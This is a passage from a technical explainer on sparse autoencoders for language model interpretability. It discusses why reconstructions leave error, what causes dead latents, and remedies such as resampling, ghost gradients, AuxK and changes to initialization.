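The second regression predicts the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix $B$:

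$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

Here $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for dictionaries that were wider or had more active latents. Shrinkage explains little of this. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the matrix only corrected their length, the errors it predicted would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activations, and the actual similarity was around 0.5.

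Engels, Smith and Tegmark call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. They split the error this way because a feature with no latent should leave linear error. Suppose French text, London and Lewisham have directions at right angles to one another, and the dictionary has latents only for the first two. The error is then the activation's component along the Lewisham direction. A matrix that keeps only this component computes the error exactly on every token.

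Encoder mistakes can leave a different kind of error, one that no matrix can predict. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, the SAE reconstructs A alone and B alone perfectly, but drops B when A is present at twice B's strength. A matrix that predicts no error for A and no error for B must also predict none for any combination of the two.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark therefore model the error as a sum of three parts:

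$$x - \hat{x} = \text{absent features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. The introduced error comes from the SAE getting the features it has learned slightly wrong. The researchers expect the absent features and the dense part to end up mostly in the linear error, and the introduced error mostly in the nonlinear error. This split can't be perfect, because in superposition the absent features overlap with the learned ones and no matrix can fully separate them.

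To check the method, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, because every direction in those was known. They then hid some latents and added noise. The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. But the method didn't work when they built the artificial activations from random directions, so the split may depend on real features being arranged much like the columns of a trained dictionary.

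At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the variance across a wide range of dictionary widths at the same L0, and only the linear error shrank. If wider dictionaries improve by learning features that narrower ones lack, those features must have been in the linear part of the error. At the other layers tested, the nonlinear error also decreased somewhat with width, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure. Small and large dictionaries also had errors on mostly the same tokens.

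Three tests suggest that the two parts differ in kind:

- If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are rarely active together, a regression can predict its squared length. (For features that are either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$, the dot product with $\sum s_i g_i$ gives the squared length directly.) Across 329 dictionaries, the length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned features.
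- The researchers trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary where the two were about equal in size. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Latents for the linear part were also about five percentage points more interpretable.
- They added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Both parts repaired the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

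The second test shows a difference of degree, since an SAE could still explain 41% of the nonlinear error, so that part has some sparse structure. The third test rules out the interpretation that the model ignores the nonlinear error.

### When one direction dominates the score

The figures so far are shares of total variance, and in many models a single direction accounts for nearly all of it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B. The first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. They help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention largely regardless of the input.

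An SAE can earn a high score by getting this one direction right. To see how much that hides, let $w_1$ be the direction's share of the total variance. Any error vector splits into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Dividing each by the variance available to it gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{along}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

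In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, less than 0.3% of the reconstruction error lay along the dominant direction, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

If the dominant direction holds 90% of the variance, for example, a reported error of 2% means that the SAE leaves 20% of everything else unexplained. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it, including these four:

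| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained, outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen dictionary has the best usual score of all nine dictionaries but the worst score outside the dominant direction. The Gemma 2 9B dictionary has the worst usual score, yet it does better than the Llama dictionary outside that direction.

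Delisle and Tan trained these small dictionaries themselves, on 5 million tokens each. The effect varies a lot among published collections. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction is typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported error. The ratio is about 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2 and 99 in Qwen Scope, though the Qwen Scope figure drops to about 1.03 after removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. Gao and colleagues largely prevented the problem by scaling every activation to the same length before training, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where the effect is small. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain either the constant term or the split between linear and nonlinear error.

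The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which latents matter. Researchers often measure a latent's importance by how much the model's loss rises when they set that latent to zero. In five of the models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important latents by this measure had a close match in a second training run on the same data, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

Suppose an activation is (12, 0), where the first coordinate is its value along the dominant direction. One latent pointing along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with a value of 12. Two tilted latents, along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), can reconstruct it equally well with a value of 10 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so nothing in the loss favours the single latent, and each training run can learn a different set of tilted latents. Removing one of the pair leaves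 (6, 8) or (6, −8). This adds a large sideways error, which makes the removed latent look very important. In a test on four of the models, removing only the sideways part of each top latent reproduced 88–100% of the average damage.

If this explanation is right, penalizing latent values should help, because the tilted pair needs values totaling 20 and the single latent needs only 12. On GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of recurring top latents from 6% to 95% and changed L0 and reconstruction by less than 1%.

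Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred. Splice loss fell by 44% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by about 1–11% on the other models. For an existing dictionary, researchers can exclude from the ranking any latents that are even slightly aligned with the dominant direction. In one test, which edited five of the top latents to try to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are", this raised the success rate on Pythia-1.4B from 0% to 32%.

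The bypass cut the error outside the dominant direction by a third on Qwen, from 33% to 22%, but by less than 5% on each of the other models. Most of that error must therefore have another cause.

### Signals that are nearly always on

Although SAEs are trained to be sparse, they regularly contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on half of them. These latents seem to reproduce dense signals in the model, though researchers had suspected that they were a fault of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents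 as before.

Some of these signals have recognisable functions. Sun and colleagues found latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which a model can use to predict a full stop. Others, near the output, promote words beginning with a particular letter. One pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair's directions makes the model more certain. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent can't be negative and the SAE needs two to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative.

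A quantity that has a value on every token takes up one active latent on every token. If a model has hundreds of such quantities, an SAE limited to 60 active latents can't represent them all, however wide it is. This would fit a constant error that shrinks with a larger $K$ but not with greater width. It would also fit an extrapolation by Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in which the total error levels off above the nonlinear error. The gap between the two would be linear error that no amount of width removes, as one would expect if part of the activation is dense.

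The evidence is indirect, because Sun and colleagues studied dense signals that an SAE does reconstruct. Nobody has measured how many other dense signals it fails to reconstruct. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE can also represent a feature poorly if the feature isn't a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes true multi-dimensional features from bundles of simpler ones. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its axes, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A feature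 is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

To search for irreducible features, the researchers grouped SAE latents with similar decoder columns and plotted what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

Mistral 7B also uses its circle of days to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. It answers 31 of 49 of these correctly, and 125 of 144 equivalent questions about months. Engels and colleagues moved the model's representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one for the other day. Positions between the days are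 also meaningful. For example, "very late on Monday" lies nearer to Tuesday.

A circle is hard to reconstruct with few active latents. If all positions on the circle are equally common, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every position exactly, but two of them must be active most of the time. If only one may be active, the four latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained, 12 evenly spaced latents leave about 2%, and 30 leave 0.4%. Pressure for sparsity therefore favours many latents that each cover a short arc. Each latent approximates its arc with a straight line, so most of the remaining error varies nonlinearly with position and would count as nonlinear error.

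In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in a larger set of curved shapes, or manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for colours, temperatures, ages and years. They distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent such a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans all the dimensions the shape occupies, like the four latents with two active. In tiling, different latents cover different regions of the shape.

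Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 and added latents one at a time to see how many it took to reconstruct each shape. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The SAEs were in a mixed state the researchers call dilution, where many partly redundant latents overlap. To represent years, most SAEs had some latents that follow the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that follow the decade. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes at about four active latents per activation and did worse with fewer or more.

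There is good evidence that curved features exist and that SAEs use more latents to represent them than they should need. It is less clear whether these features make up much of the unreconstructed part. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and they stress that a good reconstruction preserves a shape even when the latents break it into pieces. Engels and colleagues were surprised to find so few interpretable examples among the 1,000 groups they examined in GPT-2, and they couldn't tell whether few exist or their method misses most of them.

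### An encoder that picks the wrong latents

The remaining candidate is the encoder, which chooses latents in a single step and overlooked B in the earlier example. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced this with an encoder that repeats its choice several times:

$$z^{(i)} = \sigma\big(S\,z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0$$

The learned matrix $S$ lets each round correct for interference from the latents chosen in the previous round. In the example, suppose that $S$ adds half of each latent's value to the other two, which exactly offsets their overlap, and that $\sigma$ is a ReLU. The first round again gives A a value of 1.5 and B a value of 0, and the second raises B to 0.75. After five rounds, the number Nelson and colleagues used, the values are 1.97 and 0.94, close to the true 2 and 1.

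On artificial data made of sparse sums of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the repeated encoder cut the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001, so nearly all the error there came from choosing the wrong latents. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same change cut the error only from 0.179 to 0.148, and an ordinary TopK SAE had already reached 0.166. Most of the error on real activations remained even with the better encoder, and some of it must come from features that a dictionary of 4,096 latents is too small to include.

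Engels, Smith and Tegmark ran a related test on much larger dictionaries. They kept the Gemma Scope decoders for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a good combination of the same number of latents. The total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. This fits poorly with their own view that nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned. They suggest that the search mainly fixed easy linear errors such as shrinkage. The test may also understate the encoder's role, since gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination and the decoder was trained with the original, weaker encoder. Nelson and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together, but only on small dictionaries, and they did not separate linear from nonlinear error.

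## What are dead latents, and how are they revived?

Some latents never fire, so they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Researchers call these latents dead. When Templeton and colleagues tested their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet on 10 million tokens, about 22 million of its 34 million latents never fired. Dead latents use memory and computing time, and they make the dictionary much narrower in practice than its stated width.

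### The length of the test sample

No finite sample can show that a latent will never fire. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it stays inactive through a sample of $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The same latent can therefore count as dead in one test and live in another. The table gives the chance that a working latent looks dead:

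| Latent fires once in | Test on 1 million tokens | Test on 10 million | Test on 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 10 million tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 million tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In the earlier example, Lewisham occurred once in 10 million tokens. Even a perfect latent for it would count as dead in more than a third of tests on 10 million tokens. The risk is higher with real text, because mentions of a rare topic cluster in a few documents, so many samples contain none.

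Published death rates are hard to compare because studies check for dead latents over different amounts of data. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. used 10 million tokens, Bricken et al. used 100 million, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a million artificial activations.

### Latents that almost never fire

Bricken and colleagues studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. They found 168 dead latents (4%) and another 292 (7%) that fired on fewer than one token in a million. They called this second group "ultralow density" and suspected that it was a product of SAE training rather than of the language model.

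Their main evidence came from plotting how often the latents in each dictionary fire. Many of the plots had two peaks. In one dictionary, the peaks were at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the latents near the higher-frequency peak were interpretable, but almost none near the lower one were. In wide dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, the two groups overlapped, so a cutoff on frequency alone could discard useful latents. The researchers could separate the groups by also using each latent's bias and how well its encoder row matched its decoder column.

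Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder rows of these rare latents pointed in almost the same direction, though their decoder columns did not. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. The shared direction appeared again when Nanda trained an autoencoder with a different random seed, which suggested that it reflected something real in the model.

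The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, gives a likely explanation. The encoder in these dictionaries subtracts a fixed vector from every activation. Some neurons in the language model are only weakly active on any text, so their values are nearly constant after the subtraction. If a latent's weights on these neurons have the opposite sign to those values, they lower the latent's value on every token, as a more negative bias would. Training constantly pushed latents that never learned a useful direction to fire less, and they all ended up with this pattern of weights.

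On this account, ultralow density latents are failed latents that are not yet fully dead. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that longer training turned more of them into dead latents. It also means that a count of dead latents can understate how much of a dictionary is useless.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes a weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in that weight. Let $w_i$ be the encoder row of latent $i$, $b_i$ its bias and $d_i$ its decoder column, with length one. The encoder first computes the pre-activation $u_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, and the ReLU turns this into the latent's value $f_i$. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the gradients on one activation are

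$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} (\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot e)\, x & \text{if } u_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, e$$

If the latent doesn't fire, $u_i$ is negative and $f_i$ is zero, so both gradients are zero, and so is the gradient on the bias. A latent that never fires on any training activation therefore gets no updates, however large the reconstruction error is.

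On the activation (2, 0), a latent with encoder row (1, 0), decoder column (1, 0) and bias −3 has a pre-activation of 2 − 3 = −1, so it is inactive. If no other latent fires either, the squared error is 4, and this latent points in the right direction to remove it. But raising the bias from −3 to −2.99 leaves the latent at zero and the loss unchanged. The bias would have to rise above −2 to reduce the loss, so its gradient at −3 is zero on this activation, and gradient descent gets no signal to raise it.

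With TopK, a latent outside the top $K$ also outputs zero and gets no gradient, even if its pre-activation is positive.

Dead latents generally don't come back on their own, according to *A note on ghost grads*, an undated web note. They can occasionally recover by chance, though. If the encoder subtracts a shared vector from the activations, a change in that vector shifts every latent's pre-activation, which can revive a dead one. In a TopK dictionary, a dead latent can also enter the top $K$ if the values of other latents fall.

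### How working latents die

The gradient formula also shows how the sparsity penalty can produce dead latents. When a latent fires, training raises its value only if $2\,d_i \cdot e$ is greater than $\lambda$, meaning that its decoder column is aligned closely enough with the current error for the reduction in error to outweigh the penalty. Otherwise training lowers it. Early in training, many columns still point in nearly random directions and reduce the error very little. Each time one of these latents fires, its weights and bias shift so that it fires less, and it can stop firing altogether before it has learned to represent anything useful. A larger $\lambda$ makes this more likely.

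A high learning rate makes each of these shifts bigger. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 0.5 on the inputs that excite it most. An update that lowers the pre-activation by 0.15 leaves it at 0.35, and later updates can still raise it. With a learning rate four times as high, the same update lowers it by 0.6, to −0.1, so the latent stops firing and no later gradient reaches it. If an update raises the pre-activation too far, training can correct it because the latent still fires.

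Bricken and colleagues list other factors that affect how many latents die: small batches, too many training steps, repeated data or too many tokens from the same document, and the choice of optimiser (the rule that converts gradients into weight changes). They don't explain why the optimiser matters, but a calculation suggests one reason. Most SAE researchers use Adam, which divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a steady gradient moves a weight by about one learning rate per step. A single gradient after thousands of zeros moves it by about 32 learning rates in total, almost regardless of the gradient's size. Most of that movement happens after the gradient has returned to zero, so one bad update can push a rarely firing latent a long way.

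TopK has no sparsity penalty, but only the $K$ latents with the largest activations fire on each token. Training improves those latents and leaves the rest unchanged, so some latents fire more often than others. Even if all of them fired equally often, each latent in a dictionary of 2 million with $K = 32$ would be updated only about once every 65,000 tokens.

The shortage of updates gets worse with width. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for the loss to level off grew roughly as width to the power 0.6. Doubling the width therefore takes only about 1.5 times as many tokens, so the average latent gets about a quarter fewer updates. They point out that this trend must eventually end, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

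### Early death rates

Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, up to 90% died without countermeasures. They report that having so many dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse and wasted computation.

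### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by giving them new weights partway through training. Their procedure, resampling, has six steps:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activations.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these activations with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
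4. Scale the chosen activation to length one and use it as the latent's decoder column.
5. Point the encoder row the same way, with a fifth of the average length of live latents' encoder rows, and set the bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the changed weights.

Squaring the loss favours activations that the dictionary reconstructs badly, so one with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn. The short encoder row makes the latent fire only weakly at first, which limits interference with the rest of the dictionary.

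Resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents in the interpretable group than either doing nothing or restarting dead latents with random weights. However, each round caused a spike in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. All four rounds took place in the first 100,000 steps of a million-step run, so latents that died later could not be revived. By January 2024, Anthropic's researchers had found that more than half the latents in very large dictionaries could easily die even with resampling.

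### Ghost gradients

Their next remedy, which they called ghost grads, gives dead latents a gradient continuously instead of replacing their weights a few times. The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an extra loss term, which they computed as follows:

1. Run the SAE normally and record the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, here defined as those that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and replace the ReLU with an exponential.
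3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of $e$.
4. Measure the squared difference between this output and $e$.
5. Scale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total loss.

In symbols, the quantity in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = \Big\| \gamma \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} e^{\,u_i}\, d_i \;-\; (x - \hat{x}) \Big\|_2^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the scaling factor from step 3. Training treats both scaling factors as constants when it computes gradients. *A note on ghost grads* warns against also adding the decoder bias to the dead latents' output, a mistake its author had seen in several implementations.

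The exponential is useful because its slope is never zero. In the earlier example, the latent with a pre-activation of −1 had a value of zero and no gradient under the ReLU. Under the exponential, its value and slope are both about 0.37, so the error can affect its weights. Because the dead latents' output is only half as long as the error, the loss tends to fall as their values grow. This pushes their pre-activations up towards the point where they fire normally.

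Dictionaries trained this way had very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled dictionaries with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute needed to train the SAE. The researchers argued that this was often worthwhile, because training a resampled dictionary wastes at least as much compute when more than half its latents end up dead.

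In February, Anthropic's team reported that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. It had also found a bug that treated all latents as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss slightly worse, so it was unclear why the method had worked. In the March issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team wrote that several of its earlier techniques no longer helped meaningfully after other changes to training. By April it was using neither resampling nor ghost gradients.

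### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

The training recipe in the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is meant to prevent latent deaths rather than reverse them. The decoder columns start in random directions, and the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, so each latent's encoder row initially matches its decoder column. Gao and colleagues adopted the same idea at about the same time.

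To see why this helps, suppose the activation is (2, 0), the penalty is $\lambda = 0.4$, and a latent with encoder row (1, 0) has just begun to fire. If its decoder column is also (1, 0), then $2\,d_i \cdot e$ is about 4, ten times the penalty, and training raises the latent's value. If its decoder column is (0, 1), the product is about zero, so only the penalty remains and training lowers the value. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so if the encoder and decoder directions started out independent, training would initially lower the values of most latents. TopK dictionaries also benefit, because even without a penalty, training lowers the value of a latent that increases the error by adding a vector in an unhelpful direction.

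The encoder and decoder match only at the start of training. Training then adjusts them separately, because the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction the feature adds to the activation. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder columns have encoder rows that point further apart, which helps keep them from firing on one another's features.

Anthropic's April recipe also raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, so that latents could learn useful directions before the penalty reached full strength. It limited the size of each gradient and lowered the learning rate towards zero over the last 20% of training. With these changes, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end, and adding resampling or ghost gradients didn't lower the loss.

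Templeton and colleagues trained the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries with the same general recipe, but 65% of the latents in the largest one were still dead. The example results published with the recipe come from one- and four-layer models and dictionaries of 131,072 latents. The recipe leaves almost no dead latents at that scale, but it may fail on a much larger model and dictionary.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues combined the transpose start with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It marks a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without firing. On each token, it takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a prediction $\hat{e}$ of the error that the live latents left. The full loss is

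$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

The dead latents thus work like a second SAE trained on the errors of the first. As they get better at predicting the error, their pre-activations can rise until some enter the ordinary top $K$ and become live again. AuxK doesn't need the exponential that ghost gradients use, because a dead TopK latent can have a positive pre-activation that is smaller than those of the live latents. AuxK also takes much less compute than ghost gradients. The encoder has already computed all the pre-activations, so the extra loss adds only about 10% to the compute needed for training.

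In a 2-million-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, AuxK and the transpose start each made the number of dead latents fall during training, after an early spike. With both, only 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. That is still more than a million latents, but a much smaller share than the 35% and 65% in Templeton and colleagues' two larger dictionaries.

AuxK may not explain all of that difference, since the two groups used different language models, layers and SAE designs. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small with four rounds of resampling, and these had about as few dead latents as their TopK dictionaries, or fewer.

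### The January 2025 training update

The later recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is for JumpReLU dictionaries, in which a latent fires only if its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold. It adds a small penalty, called the "pre-act loss", on every latent that doesn't fire. The penalty grows as the latent's pre-activation falls further below the threshold. The team found this extremely helpful for reducing dead latents, but didn't publish death rates.

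The pre-act loss acts on any latent whenever it is inactive, whereas AuxK and ghost gradients act only on latents identified as dead. A typical latent is inactive almost all the time, so the penalty needs a tiny weight (0.000003, compared with about 20 for the sparsity penalty). The penalty pushes latents to fire regardless of the reconstruction error, so the ordinary loss has to give them a useful direction once they fire.

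The team also sets each latent's initial bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on every activation, whatever the dictionary's width. In a dictionary of a million latents, each one then fires on about 1% of activations and gets plenty of gradients from the start. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises over the entire run instead of over just the first 5%. Adam keeps its usual settings. The team says it has not tested these choices separately, so it isn't clear how much each one contributes.

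### Are revived latents useful?

A revived latent could learn a missing feature, duplicate an existing latent, or fire too rarely to make a difference. The clearest evidence that revival helps comes from Bricken and colleagues, whose resampled dictionaries had more interpretable latents as well as a lower loss. Gao and colleagues' dictionaries lacked the separate group of extremely rare latents that Bricken and colleagues had found, which suggests that most of the latents kept alive by AuxK did not fire that rarely.

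Revival can also harm latents that were working. AuxK treats a latent that fires less than once in 10 million tokens as dead and starts training it to predict the remaining error, which may pull it away from a rare feature it has learned. Gao and colleagues note that one in 10 million is therefore in some sense the lowest frequency a latent can have in their dictionaries, although the small weight on AuxK may allow lower frequencies. Waiting for more tokens before treating a latent as dead would protect rarer latents but leave truly dead ones unused for longer.

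In SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with planted features, some latents fired far too rarely to count as live, even with AuxK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found these nearly dead latents in BatchTopK dictionaries and especially in Matryoshka ones when L0 was low, at 15 active latents for data with about 34 active features. The researchers suggest that training had settled into a poor solution that small changes to the weights couldn't improve.

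These latents can't have been working detectors of rare features. The rarest planted feature is set to occur about 500 times in a million activations, so a latent that tracked it would almost certainly fire in the test. Researchers can't rule this out as easily with a real language model.

In Matryoshka dictionaries, the problem arose partly because AuxK trained dead latents on the wrong error. The first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and they leave a much larger error than the full dictionary of 4,096. Standard AuxK trains every dead latent, including those among the first 128, on the full dictionary's small remaining error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested dictionary its own auxiliary loss. This reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them, and the latents matched the planted features better, particularly at low L0.

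Keeping every latent alive does not guarantee a good dictionary. Matching Pursuit never had any dead latents on this benchmark, but its latents matched the planted features poorly. Matryoshka had the most trouble with dead latents and still matched the features best overall.

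## Why do some models and layers produce far more dead latents than others?

The share of dead latents can vary widely between models even when the training settings are the same. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with identical settings on language, vision, protein and DNA models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, a small language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They could train a dictionary without dead latents on every language model they tried, but on many of the protein and vision models, most latents were dead even with the best settings.

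Layers of a single model can differ just as much. On the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Training can't be the main cause, because most of these latents were already dead before the first update.

### A constant that outweighs the input

In layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activation have large values that barely change from token to token. (Massive activations, in contrast, are extreme values on a few particular tokens.) These dimensions give the average activation $\mu$ a great length. For a latent with encoder row $w$ and biases at zero, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

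$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part, the shift, is the same on every token, while the second part, the signal, depends on what the text, image or protein contains.

Suppose activations have 768 dimensions, one of which is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent has a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension, its pre-activation shifts by +10. The other dimensions add variation with a standard deviation of only about 1, so the pre-activation is positive on practically every token. If the weight is −0.01, the shift is −10 and the latent never fires. Random initialization usually produces larger weights than these. In 768 dimensions, an entry of a random vector of length one is typically about 0.036 in size, which shifts the pre-activation by about 36 in one direction or the other.

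A latent can therefore start out dead in two ways. In death by ReLU, its shift is so negative that no signal ever raises its pre-activation above zero. In death by TopK, its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $K$ largest, because the latents with the largest positive shifts fill the top $K$ on every token.

### Predicting the death rate from one ratio

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

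$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1,000 divided by the square root of 767, or about 36. It is also the ratio of a typical shift to a typical signal. The share of latents that start out dead by ReLU follows in four steps:

1. Each encoder row starts as a random direction of length one in $d$ dimensions. Its dot product with $\mu$ is roughly normally distributed around zero, so the shifts of different latents have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$.
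2. By the same reasoning, the signal of a typical latent has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens.
3. In a test on $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For $N$ = 100,000, $C$ is 4.26.
4. A latent is dead if its shift is below $-C\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives $-C/\gamma$.

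The result is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula can compare models of very different sizes.

With TopK, a latent has to do more than get above zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the signals are too weak to change the order of the latents much, and the $K$ places go to the latents with the largest shifts. A dictionary has $n$ latents, so the bar is the level that only a share $K/n$ of the shifts exceed. It lies $t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - K/n)$ standard deviations above zero, which gives

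$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For $K$ = 64 and $n$ = 8,192, $t$ is 2.42. At $\gamma$ = 5, $C/\gamma$ is 0.85, so the formulas give $\Phi(-0.85)$, or about 20%, and $\Phi(1.57)$, or about 94%. Other values of $\gamma$ give:

| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 50 | 47% | 99.0% |
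| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column also counts the latents in the middle column, since a latent that never gets above zero can't reach the top 64. Death by ReLU levels off at 50% because half of all random directions point away from $\mu$. In the extreme case, the same 64 latents fire on every token and the other 99.2% never fire.

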